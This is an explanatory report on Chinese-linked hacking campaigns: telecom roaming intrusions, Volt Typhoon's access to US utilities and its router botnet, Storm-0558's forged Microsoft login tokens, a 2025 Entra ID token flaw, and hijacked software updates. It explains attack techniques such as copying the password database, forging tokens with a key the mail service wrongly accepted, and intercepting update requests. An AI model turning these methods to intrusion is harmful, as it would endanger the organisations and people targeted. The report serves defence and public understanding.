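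Mobile data uses a separate private network between carriers. A roaming phone's traffic travels back to its home carrier through a tunnel. The visited carrier finds the address of the tunnel's other end on a server that the home carrier makes available to its partners. Carriers can filter all this traffic, but many have preferred to let too much through because blocking a genuine message may leave a customer without service.

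### How LightBasin moved between carriers

In October 2021 CrowdStrike described how a group it called LightBasin had exploited these links. According to the current version of that post, *LIMINAL PANDA* (2021), the hackers had probably compromised at least 13 carriers worldwide since 2019.

The hackers entered through the address servers that carriers open to their roaming partners. Firewalls usually protect these servers from the public internet, but the hackers connected from another carrier that they had already breached. They then guessed the password for remote login, trying weak ones such as "huawei". Roaming partners do not need to log in to these servers, and a firewall that allowed only address lookups and roaming data would have blocked the attempt. CrowdStrike says overly permissive rules let the hackers move from one carrier to the next.

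On one server, the hackers added firewall rules that allowed logins from five other compromised carriers. They also replaced the tool that lists those rules with a version that hid their additions. A hidden program called PingPong waited for a specially constructed ping, normally a test message between computers, and then connected to the address it contained.

Each night from 2:15 to 2:45 UTC, a script tried to contact the hackers' server. If it failed, it imitated the equipment that connects a phone to the data network and requested a session in the name of one of nine mobile subscribers. The hackers could then send commands inside what looked like a customer's mobile data, which security products seldom inspect. CrowdStrike also found that many carriers did not monitor their core systems at all.

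Another tool, SIGTRANslator, sent and received signalling messages, which include the numbers a phone has called. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Menn that the programs could retrieve specific data unobtrusively and that he had never seen so many tools built for one purpose. CrowdStrike has not said whose records the hackers took. Mandiant reported in 2020 that the same group, which it called UNC1945, reached financial and consulting firms through managed service providers, according to CyberScoop's *A China-aligned espionage group is targeting global telecoms*.

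### The changing case against China

In *Nation-State Attacker of Telecommunications Networks*, Schneier (2021) quotes CrowdStrike's original finding that there was not enough evidence to link LightBasin to any country. Many news reports linked it to China anyway, partly because of Meyers's comments. He told Menn that he was not accusing the Chinese government, but pointed out that one encryption key was in Pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese in Latin letters. He told The Washington Times (2021) that known Chinese groups had been operating on the same network and using the same unusual Pinyin.

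In November 2024 CrowdStrike decided that it had credited LightBasin with another group's work, after several groups had been active in the same network. CrowdStrike (2024) reassigned the roaming attacks and the tools PingPong and SIGTRANslator to a new group, LIMINAL PANDA. It kept the name LightBasin for the remaining activity and more than a dozen other tools.

"PANDA" is CrowdStrike's label for Chinese groups, but the company holds this attribution with only low confidence, a grade it uses when information is too fragmented for solid conclusions. It cites the Pinyin key and similar domain names, targets in countries that belong to China's Belt and Road investment programme, and software and rented servers that Chinese groups often use. CrowdStrike acknowledges that none of this is exclusive to China. It nevertheless calls LIMINAL PANDA "a likely China-nexus adversary" in the updated 2021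 post, and it described the group as a state-sponsored actor with a Chinese connection when it announced Meyers' Senate testimony that same day. On their own, the name and the testimony make the case look much stronger than it was.

The technical account of the roaming attacks is well supported, but China's responsibility for them is plausible but unproven, and later research has not settled it. *The Covert Operator's Playbook*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes attacks on carriers in Southwest Asia between February and November 2024. Unit 42 found a heavy overlap with LIMINAL PANDA and some with LightBasin's tools. It is highly confident that a state was involved but does not say which one. The hackers had set up a scanning tool to look for a particular subscriber of an East Asian carrier, but Unit 42 found no clear evidence that they had collected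 any data.

CrowdStrike's mistake was easy to make because carriers attract several intruders at once. CrowdStrike's *Nowhere to Hide* (2021) describes two separate groups inside one carrier in the Middle East, Turkey and Africa region. Unit 42 found a script that could shut down other hackers' programs.

Cybereason's *DeadRinger*, also from 2021, describes three sets of intrusions at carriers in Southeast Asia, the oldest dating to 2017. The hackers broke into the billing servers that hold call records. Cybereason attributed one set to Soft Cell with high confidence. It attributed another with moderate confidence to Naikon, a group that earlier researchers had tied to a unit of the People's Liberation Army. It linked the third with low to moderate confidence to Group-3390, a Chinese group.

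In some cases all three groups were on the same machines at around the same time. Cybereason's summary suggests that a central body was directing them, but its detailed analysis leaves open whether they were teams with one employer, separate groups that knew of each other, or groups unaware of each other. The answer affects how organised the spying appears, and if the groups were unaware of each other, several Chinese agencies could have been paying for much the same records.

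Inside Telecom's *Beijing Linked Hackers Turn Global Telecoms into Secret Spy Grid* covers a 2026 Google report on UNC2814, a China-linked group that had been breaking into carriers and governments for nearly ten years. The same year, the security company Rapid7 found hidden programs in carriers' backbone systems and linked them to China but to no known group, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Caught Deep Within Telecom Backbone Infrastructure*. The GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, explains that these programs stay inactive until they receive a particular signal, which can take months or years. A carrier may therefore have such a program even if it finds no suspicious traffic.

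## Volt Typhoon's prepositioning in critical infrastructure, 2021 to 2024

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, kept access to American water, power, transport and communications companies for years and often took little except passwords. US agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt essential services in a war or crisis. The Chinese hackers who broke into phone carriers, by contrast, mostly wanted information about particular people.

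Microsoft (2023) exposed Volt Typhoon on 24 May 2023. The group had been active since mid-2021 in Guam and elsewhere in the United States, in sectors that included communications, utilities, shipping, government and education. Guam, a US territory in the Pacific, has a major American military presence (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft judged with moderate confidence that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. But it also wrote that Volt Typhoon typically spies, and that its behaviour in this campaign suggested it meant to do so and stay hidden for as long as possible.

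In February 2024 CISA went further in advisory AA24-038A, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, which the NSA, the FBI and agencies in four other countries co-signed. The American agencies had "high confidence" that the hackers were positioning themselves to reach operational technology (OT), the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and electrical switches. The agencies found signs in some networks that the hackers had kept access for at least five years, which puts the earliest break-ins in early 2019 or before, more than two years before Microsoft's starting date.

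### Breaking in and coming back

Volt Typhoon researches a target's network, security measures and IT staff before it breaks in. It usually enters through an edge device. The hackers sometimes find zero-days, but they often use published attack code for known flaws. In one case they probably exploited an unpatched Fortinet firewall that held an administrator's login for the whole Windows network.

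The hackers then connect through the victim's own remote-access service, as an employee working from home would. CISA thinks that in some networks they may have avoided using stolen accounts outside office hours, when a login might have triggered an alert.

The hackers' main target is a file called NTDS.dit on the domain controller. It holds the username of every account on the Windows network and a scrambled version of each password. Windows locks this file while the server is running, so they make the server take a snapshot of its disk, then copy the file from the snapshot. They also copy the keys needed to decrypt it. They can then try to guess the passwords on their own computers, where wrong guesses won't lock an account or alert the victim.

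The tools for taking the snapshot and copying the file come with Windows. Unlike APT10, Volt Typhoon rarely uses malware after gaining entry. It also deletes selected log entries.

Stolen passwords stop working when staff change them, so Volt Typhoon returns to steal new ones. The hackers probably copied the password database from three domain controllers at one organisation over four years, and they copied it twice in nine months at another. At a third, they targeted a network administrator's browser history, then returned about four months later for the saved passwords and the key to decrypt them.

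CISA advises victims to assume that Volt Typhoon has every password on the network and to reset them all. It says to reset the password twice for the account that signs Windows login tickets, because Windows also stores that account's previous password.

The hackers also looked for ways into operational technology (OT). They tried manufacturers' default passwords on some OT systems, and in one confirmed case they reached a control system and could have moved to a second. At a water company, they spent nine months moving between servers, including one close to the control equipment. That server had PuTTY, a program for logging in to other machines, and the hackers looked through its saved connections. These may have given them access to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation, but CISA does not report that the hackers used the connections.

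### Ten months in Littleton, Massachusetts

On the Friday before Thanksgiving in 2023, the FBI phoned the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, which serve two towns north-west of Boston, to warn that Volt Typhoon had broken in. The general manager, Nick Lawler, told the American Public Power Association that he took the call and suspected a scam, partly because the caller wanted him to click on a link sent to his personal email. But according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months*, the FBI called his deputy, David Ketchen. Federal agents arrived the following Monday and said Littleton was one of about 200 victims.

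Investigators found that the hackers had been inside the utility's network since February. The utility had recently begun installing sensors from Dragos, an OT security company, which helped show where the hackers had gone. Dragos reports in its case study that they had used Remote Desktop and Windows file sharing close to the control systems. The case study is an advertisement for the sensors, but the utility learned of the intrusion from the FBI.

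According to SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*, the hackers wanted operating procedures for the control systems and data on the grid's physical layout. They took no sensitive customer data.

Federal officials asked to keep watching the hackers, which left the network exposed for about another month. That extra month may explain the "300 days" in SecurityWeek's headline, since at most about 290 days passed between the start of February and the FBI's call. The utility then rebuilt its network from scratch and separated the important parts. On the old network, anyone with an administrator's password could reach everything.

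Lawler has given two explanations of how the hackers got in. He told the association that a managed security provider had not finished patching a firewall, but in Boston 25 News' *Targeting American Utilities* he attributes the break-in to a zero-day in it. Both could be true if the hackers used the flaw before a patch existed and the provider was then slow to install it. If the patch was available first, the provider's delay left Littleton exposed, whereas the Cloud Hopper hackers reached their victims through the providers themselves.

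### The KV-botnet and the FBI's takedown

Volt Typhoon hid its location by relaying traffic through a network of hijacked routers and firewalls in homes and small offices. *Routers Roasting on an Open Firewall*, published by the American carrier Lumen on 13 December 2023, describes one such network, the KV-botnet. Lumen's research team, Black Lotus Labs, could follow the botnet's traffic across the company's backbone.

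The botnet had two main parts. The JDY cluster, with about 800 infected Cisco routers in an average month, scanned the internet for targets. The KV cluster usually had fewer than 100 devices, and the operators used it manually against more valuable targets. They chained several devices together, so the victim saw only the last one. That device might be in the victim's own city, in which case a firewall that blocked foreign addresses would have let the connection through.

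Most of the devices were so old that their makers no longer issued security updates. The KV malware ran only in memory, so restarting a device removed it, but the operators could infect the device again.

Lumen traced the botnet's connections to an internet provider, two telecommunications companies and a government body in Guam. It speculated that the hackers might have reached the government body through an internet provider they had already compromised. The operators managed the botnet from Chinese internet addresses during Chinese working hours, and they paused after the May 2023 disclosures. Lumen concluded that Volt Typhoon was at least one of the botnet's users, so other Chinese groups may also have used it.

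A judge signed the first warrant for a takedown of the botnet on 6 December 2023. The FBI then deleted the malware from hundreds of American routers and blocked their contact with the devices that controlled it. Restarting a router would undo the block and leave the router open to reinfection, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*.

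The operators tried to rebuild almost at once. Between 8 and 11 December they contacted more than 3,000 devices, including about a third of the Netgear ProSAFE firewalls on the internet, according to Lumen's *KV-botnet*. About a fifth of the devices communicated with the operators' server on more than one day, which Lumen counted as reinfection. But Lumen blocked traffic to the operators' old and new servers, and by the end of January 2024 it considered the KV cluster inactive. The JDY cluster had lost more than half its devices but was still running.

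Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024) reports a claim by the security company SecurityScorecard that the group had quickly set up new servers and was routing traffic through New Caledonia by September 2024. The revived network was probably the surviving JDY cluster rather than a rebuilt KV, because SecurityWeek calls the revived part JDYFJ, and Lumen had found "jdyfj" on the JDY cluster's servers in November 2023.

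SecurityScorecard also observed Cisco routers of two models over 37 days and estimated that the group might have compromised 30 per cent of them. Cyber Daily presents this as part of the comeback, but the dates it quotes, 1 December 2023 to 7 January 2024, cover the takedown and the first attempt to rebuild.

Lumen found that by June 2026 the JDY cluster had grown to more than 1,500 devices and was mostly scanning networks belonging to the US military and associated organisations. Two months earlier, CISA and its foreign partners had again named Volt Typhoon among the groups using hijacked home and office devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). Journalist Kim Zetter's *Silent Train* (2026) describes the more elaborate relay system the group now used for its break-ins.

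### Was it prepositioning or espionage?

The first argument for prepositioning is the choice of targets, since a waterworks has few secrets to steal. Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, called telecommunications and electricity "very strategic targets" and said the hackers were not attacking at random, according to Fortune (2024). The argument is persuasive for the utilities but weaker for the government bodies, IT companies and internet providers among the victims, because any intelligence service would want access to those.

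Littleton is hard to explain either way. It generates no electricity and is not part of the bulk power system, and Lawler could not see why the federal government would make it a priority. Disrupting it would mainly have affected two small towns. The hackers may simply have entered wherever they found a vulnerable firewall. But CISA notes that some smaller victims provide critical services to larger organisations or important locations, which could make them more useful to a saboteur than their size suggests.

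The agencies also argue that the hackers took little data. CISA endorses industry reports that they steal credentials and explore the network but take no other data. But CISA describes a case in which they probably took diagrams and documents about control systems and switchgear, and Dragos saw the group take maps of energy systems from several organisations besides Littleton. Some thefts may have gone unnoticed because the hackers deleted logs.

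The claim that Volt Typhoon took little data is too strong, because the group stole diagrams that show which equipment an attacker should disable. Those diagrams are better evidence of prepositioning than an absence of theft would be. The group was also conducting espionage. Mike Horka of Black Lotus Labs told Zetter in 2026 that it had also taken documents on military operations, and he called its work "a combination of the two".

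The location of the victims is weaker evidence. Guam would matter in a war over Taiwan, and Lumen thought the KV cluster's targets mainly reflected an interest in the Indo-Pacific. But Littleton is in New England, the botnet also connected to a European renewable energy firm for three months, and Dragos saw the group target electricity companies in Africa. Even in Guam, a victim's proximity to a military base does not distinguish preparation for sabotage from espionage, because bases are also targets for spying.

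The hackers' behaviour inside the utilities is more telling. They renewed their access for years, tried default passwords on control equipment and looked through saved connections to treatment plants. It is hard to see what an ordinary spy would gain from this, so the agencies' confidence seems justified for those networks, though not necessarily for every organisation that Volt Typhoon entered.

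Even with access, Volt Typhoon would still have to develop and test an attack on specific equipment to cause a particular failure. Dragos believes the group can do this, but reported in early 2024 that it had not seen the group disrupt an industrial control system.

Uren (2024), in *Volt Typhoon*, argues that for China, disrupting American infrastructure would be a way to support military action against Taiwan, not a goal in itself. Michael Mazarr, a deterrence expert at the RAND research institute, told Uren that China must not come to believe it has "some sort of magical off switch" that could delay American forces for weeks. On this view, exposing the hackers is useful even if some of them remain, because Chinese leaders can no longer count on having access when they need it.

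Uren also advises reading officials' warnings with their audience in mind. Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, told Congress that attacks could pollute water and cause "societal panic". Officials had reason to use such language because they needed lawmakers and utilities to act.

### The published evidence and China's denials

Zetter complains that officials and researchers spent years calling Volt Typhoon extremely stealthy and sophisticated while providing little evidence. The complaint is only partly fair to the 2024 advisory, which lists the hackers' commands and the log entries they leave behind. But many of the methods it describes are fairly ordinary, and it does not name any victims or explain how the agencies know that the Chinese state was responsible. Officials have not published a reliable total number of victims either. When journalists pressed them in 2024, officials said that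 any figure was probably an underestimate, according to The Record. Littleton's openness is valuable because so little else is public, although Dragos had to withhold much of what it knew because of continuing police work.

China publicly claims that Volt Typhoon is an American invention. Hot Air's *Volt Typhoon* (2024) mentions a Chinese report that disputes Microsoft's investigation. Chinese officials have also blamed criminals, but the two explanations conflict, because if criminals broke in, then Microsoft did not invent the intrusions. Criminals would also normally try to make money from their access, but these hackers stayed quietly in utilities for years.

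If the campaign were an invention, Littleton's account of its own network, the Dragos sensor data and Lumen's traffic data would have to be invented too. But all three sources are American, and Lumen worked with Microsoft and shared intelligence with the US government. The foreign agencies' signatures on the 2024 advisory are not independent confirmation, because its main finding rests on American investigations of the break-ins.

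At the Geneva meeting in December 2024, Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at China's foreign ministry, linked the intrusions to US support for Taiwan, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account quoted in Security Affairs' *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*. His remark is the closest thing to a Chinese admission, but neither he nor any other Chinese official directly said that China was responsible.

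According to WLS-AM (2025), Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, thought an official would probably not acknowledge the hacks, even in private, without instructions from the top of Xi Jinping's government. If Cary is right, the remark was a deliberate warning. Access can deter the United States only if Washington knows about it, but revealing it prompts defenders to search for it. Mazarr had described to Uren the same dilemma for possible American operations against China.

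If the American officials in Geneva understood the remark correctly, it strengthens the case that China was responsible and that the access was related to Taiwan. It does not show that China had decided to use the access or that an attack would have worked.

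## The theft of a Microsoft signing key by Storm-0558, 2021 to 2024

In May and June 2023, the Chinese hacking group Storm-0558 read the email of senior American officials without needing their passwords. It had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and used it to forge login tokens, which Microsoft's mail service accepted as genuine. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Microsoft still could not tell the board how or when the hackers had got the key.

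### How a mail service checks a login token

A token consists of several fields, such as the user's identity and organisation, followed by a signature. Microsoft explains in its developer documentation that its login service signs tokens with a private key and publishes the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but creating one requires the private key. If somebody alters a field after signing, the check fails.

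The mail service can therefore check a token without contacting the login service. This saves time when millions of people use the service, but it means the mail service does not confirm that the login service issued the token. A thief with the private key can use any computer to create a token with a valid signature.

Microsoft runs separate login systems for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, and for business accounts, which governments also use. Each system has its own signing keys. The table shows two simplified, invented tokens for the mailbox of an official at a trade ministry. The business login system issued one, and a thief forged the other with a stolen consumer key.

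| Field | What it tells the mail service | Genuine token | Forged token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key ID | Which public key to use for the check | Business-4 | Consumer-2 |
| Issuer | Which login system created the token | Business | Business |
| Tenant | Which organisation the user belongs to | Trade ministry | Trade ministry |
| Audience | Which service the token is for | Mail | Mail |
| User | Whose mailbox to open | The official | The official |
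| Expiry | When the token stops working | 11:00 | 11:00 |
| Signature | Whether the fields are unaltered | Valid | Valid |

Both tokens pass the first checks. The mail service looks up each token's key ID in Microsoft's published list, finds the public key and confirms that the signature matches. Neither token has expired, and each has the mail service as its audience and the organisation that owns the mailbox as its tenant.

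The list also shows which login system each key belongs to. Consumer-2 belongs to the consumer system, but the forged token names the business system as its issuer. A mail service that compares the two will reject the token, because a consumer key is not valid for a ministry's accounts.

Microsoft's mail service did not check whether a signing key was valid for the type of account being opened. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the company began publishing consumer and business keys in a single list in September 2018, because customers wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account. It updated its documentation to explain which keys were valid for which accounts, but it did not add the check to the software library that developers used to verify signatures. When the mail team switched to the combined list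 in 2022, its developers assumed that the library performed all the necessary checks, and as a result a consumer key could be used to open business mail.

*Compromised Microsoft Key*, a July 2023 analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the hackers forged tokens for the web version of Outlook and used them to obtain real access tokens for Exchange Online, Microsoft's business email service. Microsoft had blocked both parts of this method by early July 2023.

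### The missed retirement and the 2021 intrusion

Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Cloud providers regularly replace, or rotate, their signing keys so that a stolen key soon stops working. Microsoft's business login system did this automatically, but staff rotated the consumer keys by hand, and not often. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to manual rotation, Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys. The board found that Microsoft had no automatic alert to warn the responsible teams about old keys. The key's certificate expired on 4 April 2021, according to Wiz, yet Microsoft's services still accepted the key more than two years later.

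Storm-0558 was inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. Microsoft had bought Affirmed Networks, a 5G phone network company, in 2020. Microsoft believes the hackers had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device when it gave the engineer a corporate login and let the device onto its network without noticing the compromise. The hackers then captured a login token and reused it to pose as the engineer. They went through internal documents, apparently looking for information about identity systems and the management of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

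Microsoft suspects a connection with the stolen key, mainly because it knows of no other Storm-0558 intrusion into its network, but it gave the board no direct evidence. The group's history makes an interest in keys plausible. Google linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the hackers behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. Those hackers had looked for the source code of login systems, the engineers who wrote it and the places where companies kept their keys.

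### Whose email the hackers read

The hackers are first known to have accessed a mailbox on 15 May 2023. They may have started earlier, because Microsoft based that date on logs that it normally kept for only 30 days. They opened relatively few of the mailboxes they could reach. The board counted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The organisations included three think tanks and, outside the United States, four government bodies, four educational institutions and three private organisations.

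The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, where staff identified 13 compromised accounts. They also got into the mailboxes of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns, and Representative Don Bacon, a member of the House Armed Services Committee. They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

CISA said the stolen email was unclassified, according to CRN's *Microsoft Cloud Breach*. But several of the first State Department accounts that investigators identified belonged to people preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing that June, and their messages might have shown Chinese officials what the Americans planned to discuss.

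The choice of mailboxes is consistent with the hackers working for China. Microsoft calls Storm-0558 a China-based group with espionage aims, and the board reports that several sources link it to the Chinese government. But the board keeps many of those sources anonymous and does not give the evidence for state direction, so outsiders can check the account of the forged tokens much more thoroughly than the attribution.

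### Detection through a log that cost extra

The State Department's security staff noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The department had paid for a premium licence that included a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to mailboxes. Its staff had used three years of experience with suspicious access to write their own alert rules. One rule, called "Big Yellow Taxi", triggered an alert when applications opened mail in an unusual pattern.

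On 15 June 2023 the staff saw unusual access, and the next day the rule raised several alerts. The rule had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been legitimate, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day, Friday 16 June.

CISA later reproduced the hackers' method, except for the forgery, which required the key. It concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in the MailItemsAccessed log. However, few if any other victims had bought the log. The board also heard that few organisations analysed it in detail, so making it free would not have been enough for a small organisation without the staff to study it.

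Victims without the licence could not reconstruct what had happened. Microsoft switched on the extra logging for them, but it had not collected the earlier records. It first gave the Commerce Department 21 June as the date of the data theft, but logs it supplied later showed access on 6 June. In Britain, the NCSC spent two days collecting victims' devices because Microsoft had initially suggested that the tokens were stolen from phones.

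Microsoft first assumed that the hackers were using stolen passwords or infected devices. On 26 June it discovered that they were signing their own tokens with the 2016 consumer key. The board dates the revocation of that key to 24 June, which is hard to reconcile with its discovery two days later. After Microsoft revoked the key, the hackers turned to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes, a good sign that the forged tokens no longer worked. Microsoft could also treat any further use of the key as malicious, which helped it trace the hackers' activity.

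Many victims did not yet know that somebody had read their email. Some mistook Microsoft's warnings for spam. Bacon thought one looked fraudulent and changed his password without using the link in it. A month later, the FBI told him that hackers had compromised his account. The FBI eventually arranged for every account owner it could identify to receive a warning.

Microsoft promised in July 2023 to give standard customers detailed email-access logs for free and to keep them for 180 days by default, up from 90, CRN reported. The board later recommended much the same for all cloud providers.

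### Microsoft's changing account of the theft

In September 2023 Microsoft announced that it had finished its technical investigation and explained how the hackers had probably obtained the key. In April 2021 a consumer signing system crashed and produced a crash dump, a copy of what the program had in memory. The software should have removed the key from this copy, but a timing fault left it in. Staff then moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, and a scan for stray credentials missed the key. The hackers later took over an engineer's account that had access to that environment. Microsoft had not kept logs that would show the theft, but it called this sequence "the most probable mechanism".

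Wiz praised Microsoft's openness but wrote in Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* that the explanation "raises as many questions as it answers".

In a correction on 12 March 2024, Microsoft admitted that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It added that the timing fault could have affected whether a dump left the secure network, but not whether the key was in it. In its September account, Microsoft had described moving the dump as consistent with standard procedure, but it now wrote only that its rules had not prohibited this at the time. Its "leading hypothesis" was still that the key had left the secure network through operational errors and that the hackers had reached it through the engineer's account.

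Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that the September account was inaccurate, but waited four more months to tell its customers. It considered the errors "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who believed that Microsoft had found the cause could not properly judge their own risk.

According to the board, Microsoft no longer considered the crash dump a more likely explanation than the others. Its staff had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who stole the key during its creation and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. They were still investigating nine months after the intrusion was discovered.

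The engineer's account is a reasonable lead, since the hackers were in the network at the right time and were looking for identity data. But the key had existed for seven years when Microsoft revoked it, and no published evidence rules out an earlier theft or another route. The board also could not rule out that the hackers had taken other keys. In April 2025 Microsoft's head of security, Charlie Bell, was still referring to methods that "we suspect the actor used", according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025).

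### How much else the key could have opened

Wiz worked out which key the hackers had by comparing archived copies of Microsoft's public key list. One key that had been on the list since at least 2016 disappeared between 27 June and 5 July 2023, and its fingerprint matched the one Microsoft had published for the stolen key.

Wiz then examined which applications had trusted that key and concluded that forged tokens could have worked in SharePoint, Teams and OneDrive, and in other companies' applications with a "Login with Microsoft" option. In applications that accepted personal accounts, a thief could have posed as any personal account holder. Business users were at risk where a developer had left out the same check that Microsoft's mail team had left out. Applications that accepted users from only one organisation were not affected.

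Microsoft replied that it had not observed the "hypothetical attack scenarios" Wiz described. A spokesperson told *The Washington Post* that many of the claims were "speculative and not evidence-based", CRN reported. But Wiz had thanked Microsoft's staff for helping to ensure the post was technically accurate, and the board later agreed that the key could have given access to other applications, including some that Microsoft did not run.

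Wiz was therefore right about the key's power, though it had no evidence that the hackers had used it on anything except email. Microsoft told the board it was confident that they had not, based on its logs and its tracking of the group. Other companies cannot easily confirm this for their own applications. A thief can forge a token without contacting Microsoft, so Microsoft has no record of it, and most applications do not log which key signed the tokens they receive.

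### The Review Board's findings on Microsoft

The board blamed a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft. If the company had kept rotating its consumer keys, the 2016 key would have been useless by 2023. The hackers could not have used it to enter the State and Commerce departments' mail if the mail service had checked which accounts each key was valid for. Microsoft also had no way to recognise tokens that its own software had not produced. Such a check might have let it catch the hackers without a customer's help.

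Other large providers had taken more precautions after Operation Aurora. Where possible, Google records tokens in a database when it issues them, so a forged token has no matching entry. Amazon's cloud service gives each customer separate credentials and derives narrow signing keys from them, and each signature authorises only one specific action. Oracle requires every customer to have its own key pair. The board learned this from the companies themselves, which compete with Microsoft. It did not find that any one provider had adopted every measure it recommended, but each measure was practical because at least one major provider was already using it.

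The board also called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". Microsoft's decision to stop rotating keys, followed by two years without a replacement, is strong evidence for that criticism. The board was concerned about a separate break-in that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, in which Russian intelligence hackers reached sensitive corporate email and later source code. It urged Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a reform plan with deadlines, and to consider delaying new features until security had improved substantially. The board, which the US government later disbanded, also wanted CISA to check every year which protections the big cloud providers had adopted and to publish the results.

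### What Microsoft has changed

In November 2023, Microsoft announced a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. By September 2024, it had moved its consumer and business signing keys into hardware security modules, devices designed to prevent keys from being copied, and automated their rotation. Microsoft's progress report *Securing our future* (April 2025) adds that the consumer signing service was by then running on confidential virtual machines, which protect data in memory while a program is using it.

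Microsoft said that by November 2025 about 95 per cent of the machines that sign tokens for Entra ID, its business login system, had made the same move. Its standard software libraries were checking more than 94 per cent of Entra ID tokens within the company, up from the 90 per cent it reported in April. These libraries matter because the mail team's error came from an incomplete library.

Progress on two of the board's other recommendations is harder to judge because Microsoft gives no percentage for either. It reports "high coverage for critical tokens" in stateful validation, which checks a token against a record of those issued. For "many key types", it has also limited how much access a single key gives.

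Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of the programme's objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. The accompanying announcement, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), has no new figure for signing keys. It reports that 98.7 per cent of credentials that could let an intruder cross between separate environments are isolated, up from about 94 per cent in April 2025. Phishing-resistant logins cover 99.97 per cent of the company's user and device pairs, but they would not stop an intruder who bypasses the login with a forged token.

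All these figures come from Microsoft and measure how widely it has adopted each protection. A high percentage can still leave a serious gap if the remainder includes even one important service, such as the mail service breached in 2023.

### The cross-tenant flaw in Entra ID, 2025

In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema discovered a flaw that could have given an attacker control of almost any organisation's Entra ID tenant. *One Token to rule them all*, which he published that September, traces it to two older parts of Microsoft's system. Microsoft's services used internal "Actor tokens" to act on a user's behalf when communicating with one another, and an old interface for managing Entra ID accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from.

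Mollema had obtained an Actor token in a test tenant and tried it with the details of another tenant, expecting a refusal, but the interface accepted it. An attacker could have used the flaw to pose as a tenant's most powerful administrator, create accounts and then enter the organisation's email and files. Microsoft's separate clouds for some governments were probably safe from an attack starting in the public cloud, because they sign tokens with their own keys. Mollema tested the method only in tenants where such tests were authorised.

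As in 2023, Microsoft's software accepted a token without checking that it was valid for the account. This time nobody needed to steal a signing key, so hardware protection for the keys would not have helped.

Customers would have had even less chance of noticing than in 2023. Reading a tenant's directory through the old interface left no log, and customers' own login restrictions did not apply to Actor tokens. Changes usually left a record, but it would have looked like the work of a real administrator unless a defender knew which odd detail to search for. Organisations also invite consultants and IT providers into their tenants as guests, and Mollema thought an attacker could have followed these connections from one organisation to the next. Microsoft's own tenant would probably have been among the first compromised, and most large service providers would have been one connection further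 away.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft fixed it three days later. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records, but customers cannot fully confirm this because they have no logs of what someone might have read. Microsoft also listed the flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, as the board had asked providers to do even when customers have nothing to install.

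Microsoft has made its signing keys harder to steal, but the 2025 flaw is good evidence that the wider risk of wrongly accepted tokens remained. Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud federal systems* also reports that NIST, the US standards agency, attributes recent token attacks to a combination of weaknesses, including poor key protection, rather than to a single software flaw. Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that it was removing insecure older methods of communication between its services. When Mollema published the flaw two months later, Microsoft had not disclosed how many services still used Actor tokens.

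## Software updates hijacked inside internet providers' networks, 2020 to 2026

Storm-0558 could read Microsoft customers' email because the mail service did not check which accounts a signing key was valid for. Other Chinese groups have exploited a similar lack of checks in software updates. In these adversary-in-the-middle attacks, they intercept a program's update request and send back malware. The program runs the malware itself, so the victim does not have to open an attachment or click a link. In 2023, hackers did this from inside an internet service provider's network. In several other cases, investigators could only guess where the interception took place.

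### How a program fetches an update

A hypothetical photo editor checks for updates whenever it starts. It stores the name of its maker's update server but not the server's numerical address, so the computer looks up the address on a DNS server, which matches internet names to addresses and often belongs to the customer's ISP.

| Step | What the photo editor does | What an attacker on the path can do |
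|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | Asks for the update server's address | Reply with the address of the attacker's own server |
| Version check | Downloads a small file with the latest version number and a link | Announce a new version and link to malware |
| Download | Fetches the installer | Send a different file |
| Check | Tests the file before opening it | Pass a weak test, but not a proper signature check |
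| Installation | Runs the file | Take control of the computer |

A digital signature on the installer defeats the attack. The program being updated checks the signature with the maker's public key and refuses to run a file that an attacker has substituted. This works even if hackers control the update server, as long as the maker keeps the private key somewhere else. HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, also stops most attackers on the network path because they cannot prove that their server is the real one, but it does not help if they have broken into the real server.

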